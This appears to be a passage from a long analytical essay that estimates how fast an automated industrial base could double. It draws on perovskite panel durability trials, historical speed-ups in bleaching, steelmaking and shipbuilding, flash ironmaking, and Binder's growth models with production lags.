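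If plastic film cannot keep water out for a year, glass could replace it but would take far more energy to make. Making glass takes very roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, so the two sheets would need 160 megajoules per square metre, against about four for Binder's panel. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder expects on average, the panel would take 46 days to generate the energy used to make the glass alone, or nine days if the sheets were a fifth as thick.

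Other outdoor results vary widely:

- In northern Italy, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran two panels for a year. One held an efficiency of 12–13% after peaking above 15%, and the other fell below 7%, pv magazine's *One-year perovskite solar module testing shows promising outdoor stability* (2026) reports. Both came from the same batch, according to TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*.
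- Ulbrich, Remec and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells*, report that six full-size panels with perovskite on top of silicon ran stably for a year in Berlin.
- Tiny modules in Cyprus kept 78% of their efficiency after a year, according to Imec (2025), the Belgian research centre that made them.
- A perovskite-on-silicon cell in Bolzano, described in *Crystal-facet-directed all-vacuum-deposited perovskite solar cells*, matched a commercial silicon cell for three months. After eight months it was down to about 80% of its initial performance.

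The Bolzano cell is a reason to be cautious about short trials. In August 2026 a group led by Nanjing University and the company Renshine Solar reported full-size panels that lost 2% of their efficiency in 1,300 hours of damp heat, while panels with an older surface treatment lost 39%. The new panels also kept 96% of their efficiency after 2,200 hours of operation, according to pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for large-area perovskite solar modules* (2026). But 2,200 hours is about three months, and the field trial also lasted three months, according to Qazaq Green's *Chinese researchers develop perovskite solar module with 22% efficiency*.

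Binder's panel needs two stacked perovskite layers, and the record module of that type measures 65 square centimetres, according to Nanjing University. Nobody has shown that such a cell lasts a year outdoors in plastic film. Some loss would be tolerable, since a panel that lost 20% of its output steadily over its year would deliver only 10% less energy. But thin film may not be able to keep moisture away from the cells at all.

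The batteries in the same design carry less risk. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back, and their air electrodes use a catalyst of iron, nitrogen and carbon that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours. If the batteries discharge for 12 hours a day, the catalyst would have to work for about 4,400 hours a year, so testing it for a year's use would take six months even without stopping. If it wore out early, Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, with which the batteries would return about 50% of the stored energy instead of 55%. The base would then need about 10% more energy to charge them.

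### Getting by with less proof

As with battery cells, a long life matters less the faster the base grows. A panel that dies after 90 days is worth 88% as much as one that lasts forever if the base doubles every 30 days, but only 16% as much if it doubles every year. Equipment with a shorter life also needs less testing. By JEDEC's figures, 111 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to a year at 55 °C, so a chip with a one-year life could qualify in under five days. This reasoning doesn't apply to a dam or a pressure vessel, whose early failure could kill people or stop everything around it.

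Engineers can also build in a safety margin. If an alloy's creep life falls with the eighth power of stress, 25% more metal makes a part last about six times as long. The extra metal adds to the payback time, though. A margin also protects against a known type of failure that happens earlier than expected, but may do nothing against one that nobody foresaw.

Testing many variants side by side can also save time. If each of 50 film recipes had a 5% chance of surviving a year outdoors, the chance that at least one survived would be 92%, and the test would take one year. Robots could make the samples cheaply. But the 92% figure is correct only if the recipes fail independently, and all 50 could fail together if they shared a plastic that breaks down in sunlight.

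Simulation works best where researchers already understand how the product fails. Zhang and colleagues found that a dose of 60 kilowatt-hours per square metre of mostly ultraviolet light reproduced about two years of outdoor ageing in solar panels, and their lamps could deliver that dose in roughly two weeks. The IEC panel test uses only 15 kilowatt-hours per square metre, equivalent to about six months by the same measure. The researchers could check the match only because they had three years of outdoor data, and a panel with different materials would need its own check. Better models could reduce the number of such checks, but a model cannot include a failure that no experiment has revealed.

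The base could also install a new design immediately and monitor it. With a million panels installed, a fault affecting one in 100,000 would show up within days if it occurred early in a panel's life. But a fault that takes ten months to develop would not show up until some panels were ten months old.

### When the base has already copied a fault

Suppose all new equipment follows the new design from the day it is ready. The share of the stock that carries a hidden fault, by the time the fault shows, depends on the doubling time:

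| Doubling time | Fault appears after three months | Fault appears after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 16% | 50% |
| 90 days | 50% | 94% |
| 30 days | 88% | 99.98% |

A fault that kills each panel after one year would matter little in the bottom row, where only 0.02% of panels are that old. An event that strikes panels of every age at once, such as a hard frost or a storm, would be far more dangerous. If a panel design introduced in April could not survive its first December frost, a base that doubled monthly would lose all but 0.4% of its panels and fall back to April's power supply. An overnight test in a freezer would reveal that weakness, so the realistic threat is a combination of stresses that nobody thought to test. Sending early panels to both hemispheres would expose them to winter and summer within a few months.

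Losing the power supply would also stop the factories that make replacement panels, and the metal in aluminium cells would freeze. The base could protect itself by keeping some power plants of a proven design, but this would raise its average energy payback time. If proven panels took 100 days to generate the energy used to make them and new ones took ten, keeping a tenth of capacity in proven panels would raise the average from ten days to 19. Using two new designs with different plastics would add much less to the payback time and would protect against any fault that the two did not share.

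## How far process times have fallen before

Estimates of very fast industrial growth usually assume that engineers will redesign the slow steps. Past redesigns give some idea of how much time new ones might save and how long industry might take to adopt them. The bleaching times in the table come from the article *Bleaching* in the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and the other entries are round figures for ordinary practice.

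| Process | Old method | New method | Times faster | First working version | Wide use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleaching cloth | Sunlight and sour milk, up to eight months | Chlorine, about two days | 120 | 1785 | About 1815 | 30 years |
| Tanning leather | Oak bark, about a year for a thick hide | Chromium salts, about a day | Several hundred | 1884 | About 1910 | 25 years |
| Turning iron into steel | Cementation, about three weeks | Bessemer converter, 20 minutes | 1,500 | 1856 | About 1880 | 25 years |
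| Refining steel | Open hearth, about ten hours | Basic oxygen converter, 40 minutes | 15 | 1952 | About 1970 | 20 years |
| Smoothing plate glass | Grinding and polishing, several hours to a day | Float line, about an hour | 5 to 25 | 1959 | Late 1970s | 20 years |
| Painting a car | Oil varnish, two to four weeks | Nitrocellulose lacquer, one to two days | 15 | 1923 | Late 1920s | 5 years |

Some of these figures overstate the gain. For example, tanners used chromium mainly for thin shoe leather, and they had already cut the time for thick hides to weeks by tumbling them in strong bark extract.

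In each case the new method relied on a different physical process. The tannins in bark are large molecules that move slowly into a hide, whereas chromium salts are small and enter quickly. Varnish hardens as its oil reacts with air, while lacquer dries as its solvent evaporates. Float glass spreads flat on a bath of molten tin, so it needs no polishing.

### Bleaching

Raw linen and cotton are brownish. In the early eighteenth century, Scottish manufacturers sent their linen to Holland in March to be bleached and got it back at the end of October. Dutch bleachers steeped it in hot potash solution for about a week and in buttermilk for five or six days, then kept it wet on the grass for several months. Sunlight and air slowly oxidised the coloured matter so that the alkali could wash it out. Extra workers could spread out more cloth, but they could not speed up the oxidation.

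The first improvement to bleaching still relied on sunlight. In the 1750s Francis Home, an Edinburgh physician, proposed replacing the sour milk with dilute sulphuric acid, which had recently become much cheaper. This cut souring from six weeks or more to a day at most, and the whole process from eight months to four. Encyclopaedia Britannica notes that merchants could therefore "trade with less capital", because they had less cloth lying in fields.

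Chlorine replaced sunlight for bleaching cloth. Dissolved in water, it oxidises the coloured matter within hours. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered chlorine in 1774, and the French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet showed in 1785 that it whitened cloth. James Watt, the steam engine builder, saw Berthollet's experiments in 1786. The next year he had his father-in-law's works near Glasgow bleach 1,500 yards of linen with chlorine.

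Berthollet's first liquor was so strong that it damaged the cloth, and the gas was dangerous to workers. He found that diluting the liquor protected the cloth. Adding potash reduced the smell, but the mixture lost its strength when stored. Bleachers needed to know how strong each batch was, so Watt measured how much liquor it took to remove the colour from a fixed amount of dye. Even in 1795 it was not always clear that chlorine was cheaper than the old method, according to *Bleach and the industrial revolution in textiles* by the physicist Richard Jones, on Soft Machines. The lasting solution was a dry powder of chlorine and lime, which Charles Tennant patented in 1799. Bleachers could store it, ship it and mix it to a standard recipe.

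A Lancashire bleacher later received 1,400 pieces of muslin on a Tuesday and returned them white that Thursday. Muslin is cotton, which is easier to bleach than linen, so the 120-fold gain in the table is too high for linen.

### Steelmaking

Steel is iron with a small amount of carbon. In cementation, steelmakers packed bars of nearly pure iron in charcoal, sealed them in a stone chest and kept them at about 1,100 °C for a week or more. Heating and cooling brought the total to about three weeks. The process was slow because carbon had to diffuse into solid metal, and at that temperature it takes about two weeks to reach the middle of a bar 16 millimetres thick. A much higher temperature would have sped up diffusion but melted the bars. The bars often came out with more carbon near the surface than in the middle.

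In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could remove the excess carbon from liquid pig iron by blowing air through it. The oxygen in the air burned the carbon, and the bubbles stirred the melt, so nothing had to diffuse far. The reaction also gave off enough heat to keep the metal liquid.

Bessemer's steel had three faults, which took very different times to cure:

- Oxygen left in the metal made it crumble when rolled. Robert Mushet found within about a year that adding manganese cured this, and Soft Machines credits manganese with making the process viable.
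- Phosphorus made the steel brittle when cold, and most European ore contained it. Bessemer avoided the problem by buying purer iron. In 1878 and 1879 Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist showed that a lining of burnt dolomite, with lime added to the melt, would remove phosphorus. That was more than 20 years after Bessemer's announcement.
- Nitrogen from the air also made the steel brittle. The cure was to blow pure oxygen, which was too expensive until large air-separation plants existed. The first commercial plant to do so opened at Linz in Austria in 1952, after 96 years.

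Meanwhile, many steelmakers moved to a slower process, the open hearth, which dates from the 1860s. It melted iron and scrap in a shallow bath under a flame and took about ten hours. This left time to test samples and correct the mixture, and the furnace could use far more scrap than a Bessemer converter. By about 1910 the open hearth made more steel than the Bessemer process in both Britain and the United States. Even if an industrial base doubled every month, a ten-hour delay would slow its growth only slightly, so better steel could easily justify the extra time.

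Operators later blew oxygen into open hearths through lances in the roof, which roughly halved the time. The oxygen converter at Linz cut it to 40 minutes. The Austrians had gone from their first trials to a commercial plant in about three and a half years. Japan was building new steelworks at the time and made about four-fifths of its steel with oxygen converters by 1970. American companies had many working open hearths and did not close the last one until 1991.

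### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, 16 American shipyards delivered 2,580 cargo ships of one design, the Liberty ship. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives the days from laying the keel to delivery at the four largest yards:

| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Shipbuilding | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 7 |
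| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon Shipbuilding | 253 | 25 | 20 |
| Average | 232 | 35 | 22 |

The *Robert E. Peary* was built in seven days as a publicity stunt. It was launched 4 days and 15 hours after its keel was laid, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*. Richmond's next fastest ship took 25 days.

The number of ways, the berths where crews assembled the hulls, limited production of these ships. Nothing in them had to cure or grow. The yards welded large sections elsewhere and lifted them into place, so each hull spent less time on the ways. Naval Gazing reports that this time fell by an average of 80% between a yard's first and tenth rounds of ships, and that Oregon reached 17 days. At that pace, Oregon could launch about 19 ships a month from its 11 ways. As with today's record factory builds, the count leaves out earlier work, in this case the work crews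 did on the sections before they laid the keel.

New equipment and a poor start may explain much of the fall in labour per Liberty ship, which economists long treated as a clean example of learning by doing. Earlier research had found that each doubling of a yard's total output cut the labour per ship by 12% to 24%. Thompson found from California Shipbuilding's records that the yard had kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workshops. The first two investments, for the ways and their supporting plant, made up only a third of the total. He attributes perhaps half of the growth in labour productivity to a poor start, because workers built the first dozen or so ships while the yard was unfinished. After allowing for equipment, quality and other changes, he found almost nothing left for learning to explain. The later journal article of the same title, Thompson (2001), is more cautious and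 concludes that estimates of learning depend on whether they include the new data on equipment. These results are for hours of labour, and nobody has divided up the fall in building days in the same way.

More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, and some ships broke badly. Thompson blames poor supervision and defective welds, encouraged by bonus payments for fast work. He found that ships built with less labour were more likely to crack.

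Speed was only part of the reason the hulls cracked. Cracks could start at bad welds, but square hatch corners concentrated the stress, and the wartime steel became brittle in cold water. The hulls also lacked riveted seams, which can stop a crack from spreading, because builders had chosen welding, largely for its speed. Yards greatly reduced the problem by rounding the hatch corners and riveting straps to the hulls, and they continued to build quickly. Tighter steel standards followed in the late 1940s.

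### Titanium, timber and whisky

Titanium producers still use the process that William Kroll developed in the 1930s and 1940s. They feed titanium tetrachloride into a sealed steel vessel of molten magnesium at 800 to 900 °C. The reaction is fast but gives off so much heat that operators have to add the tetrachloride slowly. It leaves a porous mass of titanium full of magnesium and magnesium chloride, which take days to boil off under vacuum. Including cooling, a batch takes one to two weeks.

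In 2000 researchers at Cambridge described a way to make titanium directly from its oxide with an electric current in molten salt, but it has not displaced the Kroll process. Any oxygen left in titanium makes it brittle, and the last traces are difficult to remove. The time a Kroll batch takes would matter little to an industrial base that doubled every year. Kroll titanium is expensive mainly because of the magnesium, electricity and handling it needs.

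An oak board 25 millimetres thick takes about a year to dry in the open air. A heated kiln cuts that to a month or two, but drying the board much faster splits it because the surface shrinks before the middle. Plywood makers avoid the problem by drying sheets a few millimetres thick, which takes minutes.

The legal definition of Scotch whisky requires at least three years in oak casks. Some distillers use heat or ultrasound to draw flavour out of wood within days, but they can't call the result Scotch. Research can't shorten that kind of wait unless customers accept a different product.

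### Flash ironmaking

Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen. A blast furnace removes the oxygen from lumps of ore over several hours. Flash ironmaking drops finely ground ore through very hot gas, which can remove the oxygen in seconds because the grains are so small.

In November 2024 a Chinese team led by Zhang Wenhai wrote that flash ironmaking takes three to six seconds, compared with five to six hours in a blast furnace, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s explosive ironmaking breakthrough achieves 3,600-fold productivity boost*. Most of the published measurements come from the University of Utah. *Development of the Flash Ironmaking Technology (FIT) for Green Ironmaking* (Sohn, Elzohiery and Fan, 2021) describes a laboratory reactor 19 centimetres wide that used hydrogen to remove over 90% of the oxygen from iron ore in a few seconds at 1,175 °C. With methane, it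 removed about 80% in eight seconds.

Sohn's group then ran a reactor 80 centimetres wide and two metres tall, which took 1 to 7 kilograms of ore an hour. The American Iron and Steel Institute's *A Novel Flash Ironmaking Process* (2018), the final report on the project, gives 95% to 100% conversion to metal in two to ten seconds at about 1,300 °C. The reactor was designed for 43 tonnes a year, but the team never ran it at that rate. Some plants using competing processes already make about 1.6 million tonnes a year each, roughly 37,000 times the reactor's design capacity.

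A 3,600-fold cut in reaction time does not imply a 3,600-fold rise in output. By Little's law, a reactor that takes 7 kilograms of ore an hour and holds each grain for five seconds has only about 10 grams of ore inside it at any moment. The Utah reactor has a volume of about one cubic metre, so at that rate it could make roughly 0.12 tonnes of iron a day per cubic metre, compared with more than two for a good blast furnace. A commercial flash furnace would carry much more ore in its gas, but the Utah tests do not establish how much more.

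The Chinese team has a larger pilot plant than Utah's. bne IntelliNews' *New Chinese iron-making method increases production speed 3,600-fold* describes the process as commercially viable after a 2013 patent and more than a decade of work. Wang (2025) is more sceptical in *‘Flash Ironmaking’ and Beijing’s Lead in Industrial Technologies*, pointing out that the November 2024 paper is a review, that the process is at the pilot stage, and that only the nozzle that sprays in the ore is in commercial production.

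ChemAnalyst's *China Unveils New Iron-Making Technology* reports that one nozzle can inject 450 tonnes of ore an hour and that a furnace with three could make 7.11 million tonnes of iron a year. The annual figure is calculated from the nozzle's capacity and holds only if all three run every hour of the year on ore that is 60% iron, with no iron lost. No furnace has produced that much. The Chinese process collects liquid iron in a pool at the bottom of the furnace. *Numerical simulation of the effects of lance velocity and immersion depth* (2026), a computer study of this pool, notes that research on it remains limited.

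ZESTY, a pilot plant in Australia, is testing a cooler version that uses hydrogen, according to Sabah and Brooks's *Development of Flash Reduction Technologies in H2DRI Processes*.

Plans for larger flash plants have slipped before. Slides from the American Department of Energy (2016) show an industrial pilot starting in 2017 or later, with options of up to 100,000 tonnes a year. Two years later the American Iron and Steel Institute recommended one of 3,000 tonnes. Other new ironmaking methods suggest how long a flash plant might take. The mining company Fortescue approved a plant for 1,500 tonnes a year in November 2023 and got its first liquid iron in August 2026, according to SMM's *FMG's smelter taps first hot metal*. The American firm Hertha Metals, which has a pilot plant for a different one-step process, expects to open a 10,000-tonne plant in late 2027 (SteelOrbis' *Hertha Metals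 breaks ground on $100 million high-purity iron plant in Texas*). If flash ironmaking needed a pilot, a demonstration plant and then a full-size plant, and each took as long as Fortescue's, the full-size plant would start in about eight years.

The time saved would hardly affect the doubling time, because six hours adds only 0.6% to the cost of ore even if the base doubles every month. Flash ironmaking would help more by removing the need for coke ovens and for plants that bake ore into pellets, so the base would have less to build.

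### Judging an assumed cut

Speeding up an existing mechanism has usually given much smaller gains than replacing it. Sulphuric acid halved bleaching time, oxygen lances roughly halved the time in open hearths, and copper refiners have not quite doubled their current density. Timber kilns and steam-cured concrete gained more, about tenfold. Most of the replacements in the table gave 15-fold or more. Making the piece thinner can give a large gain with the same physics, as continuous annealing did for sheet steel. Anyone who assumes a cut of more than about tenfold should therefore be able to name the new mechanism or the thinner product.

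The table includes only successes, so it doesn't show how likely a proposed replacement is to work. It leaves out titanium and the many processes that nobody found a way to improve. The intervals also depend on the starting date. Counting from Scheele's discovery of chlorine adds 11 years to the bleaching interval. Direct lithium extraction, which replaces evaporation, is still too new to have an interval.

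Part of each interval was spent waiting for old equipment to wear out, as with the American open hearths. A fast-growing industrial base would mostly avoid this wait. If it doubled every year and built only the new type of plant, the old type would make up an eighth of its capacity after three years.

It is harder to judge how much of the remaining time abundant research labour could save. A trial of chlorine on cloth takes hours and a Bessemer blow takes 20 minutes, so experiments alone can't account for the 14 years before bleaching powder or the two decades before a way was found to remove phosphorus from Bessemer steel. For much of that time, people probably didn't know what to try, and many more researchers might have found the answers far sooner. They could have saved less time at Pilkington, the British company that invented float glass, which ran a full-size line for 14 months before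 it made glass good enough to sell.

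## Adding the durations up to a floor

Calculating a floor requires the payback time of the whole base, each main input's share of that time, and each input's lag. The growth equation for many inputs then gives the doubling time at which those inputs use all the output.

### A worked example

Suppose a base has a payback time of one year. Buildings and other structures make up 50% of the base and have a lag of six months. Equipment makes up 49%, with a lag of one month, and chips make up 1%, with a lag of three months. This resembles Binder's fastest-growing economy, in which structures and everything else have about equal weight. Without lags, the base would double in 253 days (0.693 × 365).

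With lags, the simplest method is to guess a doubling time and work out what share of output each input would take. At 253 days the growth rate is 1 a year, so structures would take 1 × 0.5 × exp(0.5), or 82% of output. Equipment and chips bring the total to 137%, so the base cannot grow that fast. Doubling in 365 days would take only 86% of output, so the base can grow faster. At 323 days the total is 100%, with structures taking 58%, equipment 41% and chips 1%.

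If better products and machines cut the payback time to 14 days while the lags stayed the same, the base would double in 55 days, compared with about 10 days without lags. A 26-fold gain in productivity therefore makes growth only about six times as fast. Structures now take 87% of output, because the base has to commit their materials when it is a tenth of the size it will be when they open.

Changing one lag at a time shows which durations matter:

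| Change | Doubling time with a one-year payback (days) | Doubling time with a 14-day payback (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 323 | 55 |
| Lag for structures falls to 3 months | 293 | 36 |
| Lag for structures rises to 12 months | 380 | 89 |
| Lag for equipment rises to 2 months | 330 | 56 |
| Lag for chips rises to 6 months | 323 | 55 |
| Deep mines with a 2-year lag take over 1% of the payback time from equipment | 330 | 81 |

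The mines are the same size in both columns, but they take under 4% of output in the slow base and 63% in the fast one. A two-year lag is long even for a deep mine, because it implies that most of the spending comes early. With a one-year lag, the fast base would double in 58 days.

Chips hardly matter in the table because the lag for structures is twice as long. They would matter more if construction became very quick. With a 14-day payback, an 11-day lag for structures and a five-day lag for equipment, the base would double in 17 days, and chips would take 22% of output. Cutting the lag for chips from three months to 50 days would then shorten the doubling time by another two days.

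### Three kinds of floor

The floor depends on the products and processes assumed. An estimate can assume today's processes (e.g. curing precast concrete for two weeks), the fastest demonstrated ones (e.g. curing it for a day), or redesigned products (e.g. a building with a steel frame). Much of the difference between published figures comes from this choice.

In the worked example, halving all three lags cuts the doubling time from 323 to 289 days if the payback time stays at one year. So faster versions of today's processes help only a little, and a much shorter doubling time requires equipment that takes less output to make.

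### Today's processes

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his 2026 series, Binder holds technology fixed apart from the robots and computers that replace workers. He takes government tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another, adds the equipment and buildings each industry holds, and calculates how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested all their output. In the model, plants run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. The growth rate is 0.79 a year without lags and 0.49 with a two-year lag for structures.

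The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months:

| Lag for equipment | No lag for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| 5 weeks | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| 3 months | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| 6 months | 13.0 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.1 |

Two inputs, the payback time and its split between structures and equipment, are enough to get close to these figures. Binder applies a lag only to growth above a 5% interest rate, because measured capital costs already include interest. Applying lags the same way with an equal split gives 0.65 a year for lags of six months and five weeks, compared with 0.66 from his 398 industries. For a two-year lag on structures alone, it gives 0.47, compared with his 0.49. The industry detail therefore adds little to the result once the payback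 time and its split are known.

Binder also adds other factors one at a time. If labour cost nothing, the economy would double in ten months. Paying for robots and computing raises this to 11, and doubling the cost of mining and fuel raises it to 12. Lags of one month for equipment and six for structures raise it to 14. If people also consume as much as a standard economic model of saving predicts, the doubling time is 26 months. If every machine runs every hour of the week, a theoretical maximum, the doubling time with lags but no consumption is nine months. In that case lags cut the growth rate by 21%, compared with 12% at today's working hours, because the same delay reduces the growth rate by a larger share when growth is faster.

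The doubling time depends less on the price of robots than on the source of energy. Without lags, it rises from 11 months to 18 if robots and computing cost ten times as much. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries has the same effect, even at the costs Binder expects in 2030.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of roughly a year for the first doublings agrees with these figures. Saville's estimate of three to seven years, in Counting Atoms, is for expanding particular industries with today's workers and suppliers, so it doesn't contradict them.

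The economy could not reach this floor immediately, because it now makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In August 2026 Binder estimated that overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Binder also calculated that an economy already arranged for growth would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output.

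Robot production might grow faster than industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* looks at past surges in demand, such as those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production growth sped up by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The same acceleration today would double output of four-legged robots every five to eight months and of more established types every ten to 16 months. Robot makers can probably grow this quickly because they are small and buy parts from much larger industries, which industry as a whole could not do.

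Epoch AI also reports that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China, six to nine months at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. By Binder's table, taking two years to build a factory instead of one adds about six weeks to the doubling time.

### The fastest demonstrated processes

In the third part of his series, Binder gives each industry its own lags for construction, start-up, production and shipping. He then removes permits and paperwork, and shortens the physical work to the fastest times that anyone has shown to be possible. His production times include these:

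| Step | Time today | Time in the automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Most manufacturing | 1 to 3 weeks | About a third as long |
| Oil refining, petrochemicals and fertiliser | Hours to a day | About a third as long |
| Iron and steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Aluminium, cement | 1 week | 2 to 3 days |
| Advanced chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Drugs made in living cells | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 60 days |
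| Crops | 60 days | 48 days |
| Timber, from existing forests | 90 days | 72 days |

For equipment, he uses estimates of nine to 12 months to assemble an aircraft and 12 months to build a ship's hull. Shipping gets 1.3 to 3 times faster, depending on the mode of transport.

Some of these times are too short and others, such as the two weeks for precast concrete, are too long. Thirty days for an advanced chip is a forecast, since Rapidus has promised 50 and not yet achieved it. Neither error matters much at Binder's growth rates, because a 60-day error on a small input adds little when the base doubles every six months or so.

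Even with these shorter lags, the growth rate is only 0.68 a year, which gives a doubling time of 12 months. Larger gains come from making the base cheaper to copy. A robot economy needs no offices, canteens or drivers' cabs, and removing them raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time to nine and a half months. Binder is most confident about this change. He then assumes that plants are better managed, that equipment is cheaper and shorter-lived, and that robots do more of the work in place of specialised machines. Together these changes bring the doubling time to about six months.

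Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, estimated how much less material each type of equipment could use if it were built for a shorter life. Nobody measured these savings, and Binder describes the estimates as ballpark figures.

Older production methods also save equipment. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, and cheap robots would make the extra labour worthwhile. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each of 97 products from American tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For the products he could compare in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, the doubling time was about seven months. It fell to between four and a half and five months when he included all 97 products, some of which he could compare only by inflation-adjusted sales, and also allowed for better management and shorter-lived equipment.

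His central range for the third part is a doubling time of four to eight months. He thinks methods used now or in the past are unlikely to do much better. The lower end is less certain because it combines several changes that nobody has tried together.

### A redesigned energy system

In the fourth part of the series, Binder asks how fast an energy system could copy itself if engineers designed every component for that purpose. His answer is the system of thin plastic panels, copper cables, aluminium power lines and iron batteries whose durability outdoors is still unproven. Its energy payback time, or how long it must run to supply the energy that went into making it, is 10.4 days with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line.

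That figure leaves out the factories. Binder includes them by solving:

1 = g·τ₀ + g²·τ₁

where τ₀ is the energy payback time of the system itself and τ₁ measures the energy in the factories that make it. The term contains g squared because machines in a growing base are young. Their average age is 1/g, so faster growth gives them less time to repay the energy used to build them. With τ₀ at 10.4 days and τ₁ at 154 square days, g is about 0.054 a day and the doubling time is 13 days. The system then spends 56% of its energy on copying itself and 44% on building more factories.

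Lags lengthen the doubling time further:

| Design | Energy payback time (days) | Doubling time without lags (days) | Doubling time with lags (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

These times are for a supply chain on one site. When Binder adds a delay of up to 12 days to every link in the chain, the doubling time is still about a month or less for all four designs.

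The lags themselves come from two lists, which differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Duration | Time | Who or what estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Refining copper and nickel | 7 days | Binder |
| Installing batteries and charging them for the first time | 2 days | Binder |
| Putting up a section of power line | 1.5 days | Binder |
| Laying panels and waiting for sunrise | 1 day | Binder |
| Firing porcelain | 1 day | Binder |
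| Smelting aluminium | 1 day | Binder |
| Cooling steel after casting | 18 hours | Binder |
| Making the raw chemicals for plastics | 12 hours | Binder |
| Making the materials for a new factory | 1 to 2 days | Claude |
| Building and assembling the factory | 1 to 2 weeks | Claude |
| Heating up the hottest plants | 1 to 2 more weeks | Claude |

Copper refining is the slowest step, but copper and nickel account for only about 4% of the energy, so doubling their refining time would have little effect. Aluminium matters more, because it accounts for almost three of the 10.4 days of energy payback. Binder allows one day for smelting it, but the metal stays in a pot for about nine. If the factories were free, allowing nine days for smelting would lengthen the doubling time of the design with storage and a long line from 8.7 days to about ten.

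The factory build times are a bigger uncertainty. Claude estimated them for all 36 types of plant in the design, at two to three weeks for most and up to five weeks for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns. Claude also sized the lightest plant that could do each job for a year. The quickest car factory took 168 days to build. If each of Binder's plants took six months instead, with its energy spent evenly over that time, the 16-day doubling time in the table would become about 33 days.

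Binder checked the size of the plants by assuming they need as much equipment and as many buildings as today's industry uses, and found a doubling time of 32 days before lags. With six-month construction, the doubling time would be roughly two months if all the extra energy goes into factories. So the energy system could still double much faster than today's economy, but doubling in weeks would require building factories several times faster than anyone has.

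### Whether the rest could keep up

Binder's result is a limit on energy supply alone, and he leaves open whether something else would limit growth sooner. He expects mining and smelting to cause little trouble. Vehicles, robots and chips have longer and more complicated supply chains, which he finds harder to analyse from basic physics.

Assuming current technology but removing what only human workers need, he calculates a growth rate of 1.15 a year without lags. If energy also cost nothing, the rate would rise to only about 1.5, which would shorten the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. Machine tools, steel and similar industries would then limit growth.

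Individual industries also limit how fast the base can double. By Binder's figures, today's machine-tool industry takes about 29 days to make the machine tools needed to double itself, including those its suppliers use. With a one-month lag, the single-input limit means its doubling time is at least 36 days. The same limit for computing hardware, with its four-month chip cycle, is about 45 days. A base with a 16-day energy system but otherwise unchanged machine tools and chips would therefore need at least about a month and a half to double, and probably longer because it has to supply all its needs at once.

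Making everything smaller is one way to redesign machine tools. The engineer who estimated a five-week doubling time started from an ordinary machine shop that could copy itself in about a year. He shortened that time by running the shop around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment, but the largest gain came from the smaller size. The small factories would later build full-sized ones. He accepted that electric motors and ovens do not follow his scaling rule, and he did not work out how many of the small factories would have to switch to making large equipment, or when.

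### Weekly doubling and the comparison with flies

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly doubling times might fall from a year to weeks or days. They think robots would probably double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

To go from doubling every year to doubling every two weeks, an industrial base's growth rate must itself double almost five times. If each of those increases takes one doubling of the base, the base would end up 26 times its original size. If each takes five, it would end up about 12 million times as large. Binder calculates that solar panels covering all the world's land could supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times present power use, which is a little over eight doublings. If each doubling of the growth rate took five doublings of the base, a base that started at today's size would run out of land when it was doubling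 about every four months. If it started at 1% of that size, it could reach a doubling time of about six weeks.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss weekly doubling and describe three phases of growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves, and finally factories build products atom by atom. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have also made the comparison with fruit flies.

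Binder also compares his solar power system with life, and reaches a more limited conclusion. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up a building or send power to a distant city. His simplest design, with no storage and no long power line, has an energy payback time of 1.7 days. Even ignoring factories and lags, it could not double in less than 1.2 days. Including factories, it needs almost a week.

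He estimates that using only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows would cut the 1.7 days to 0.4. Advanced nanotechnology that needed no transport might double its energy supply within several days, and he can't rule this out from energy alone. If it had to store power overnight and move it across a country, doubling would still take weeks. These calculations are better evidence on doubling in days than a comparison with flies, because they include the energy that industry needs. But they don't include a design for the robots and factories.

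### Objections to very fast growth

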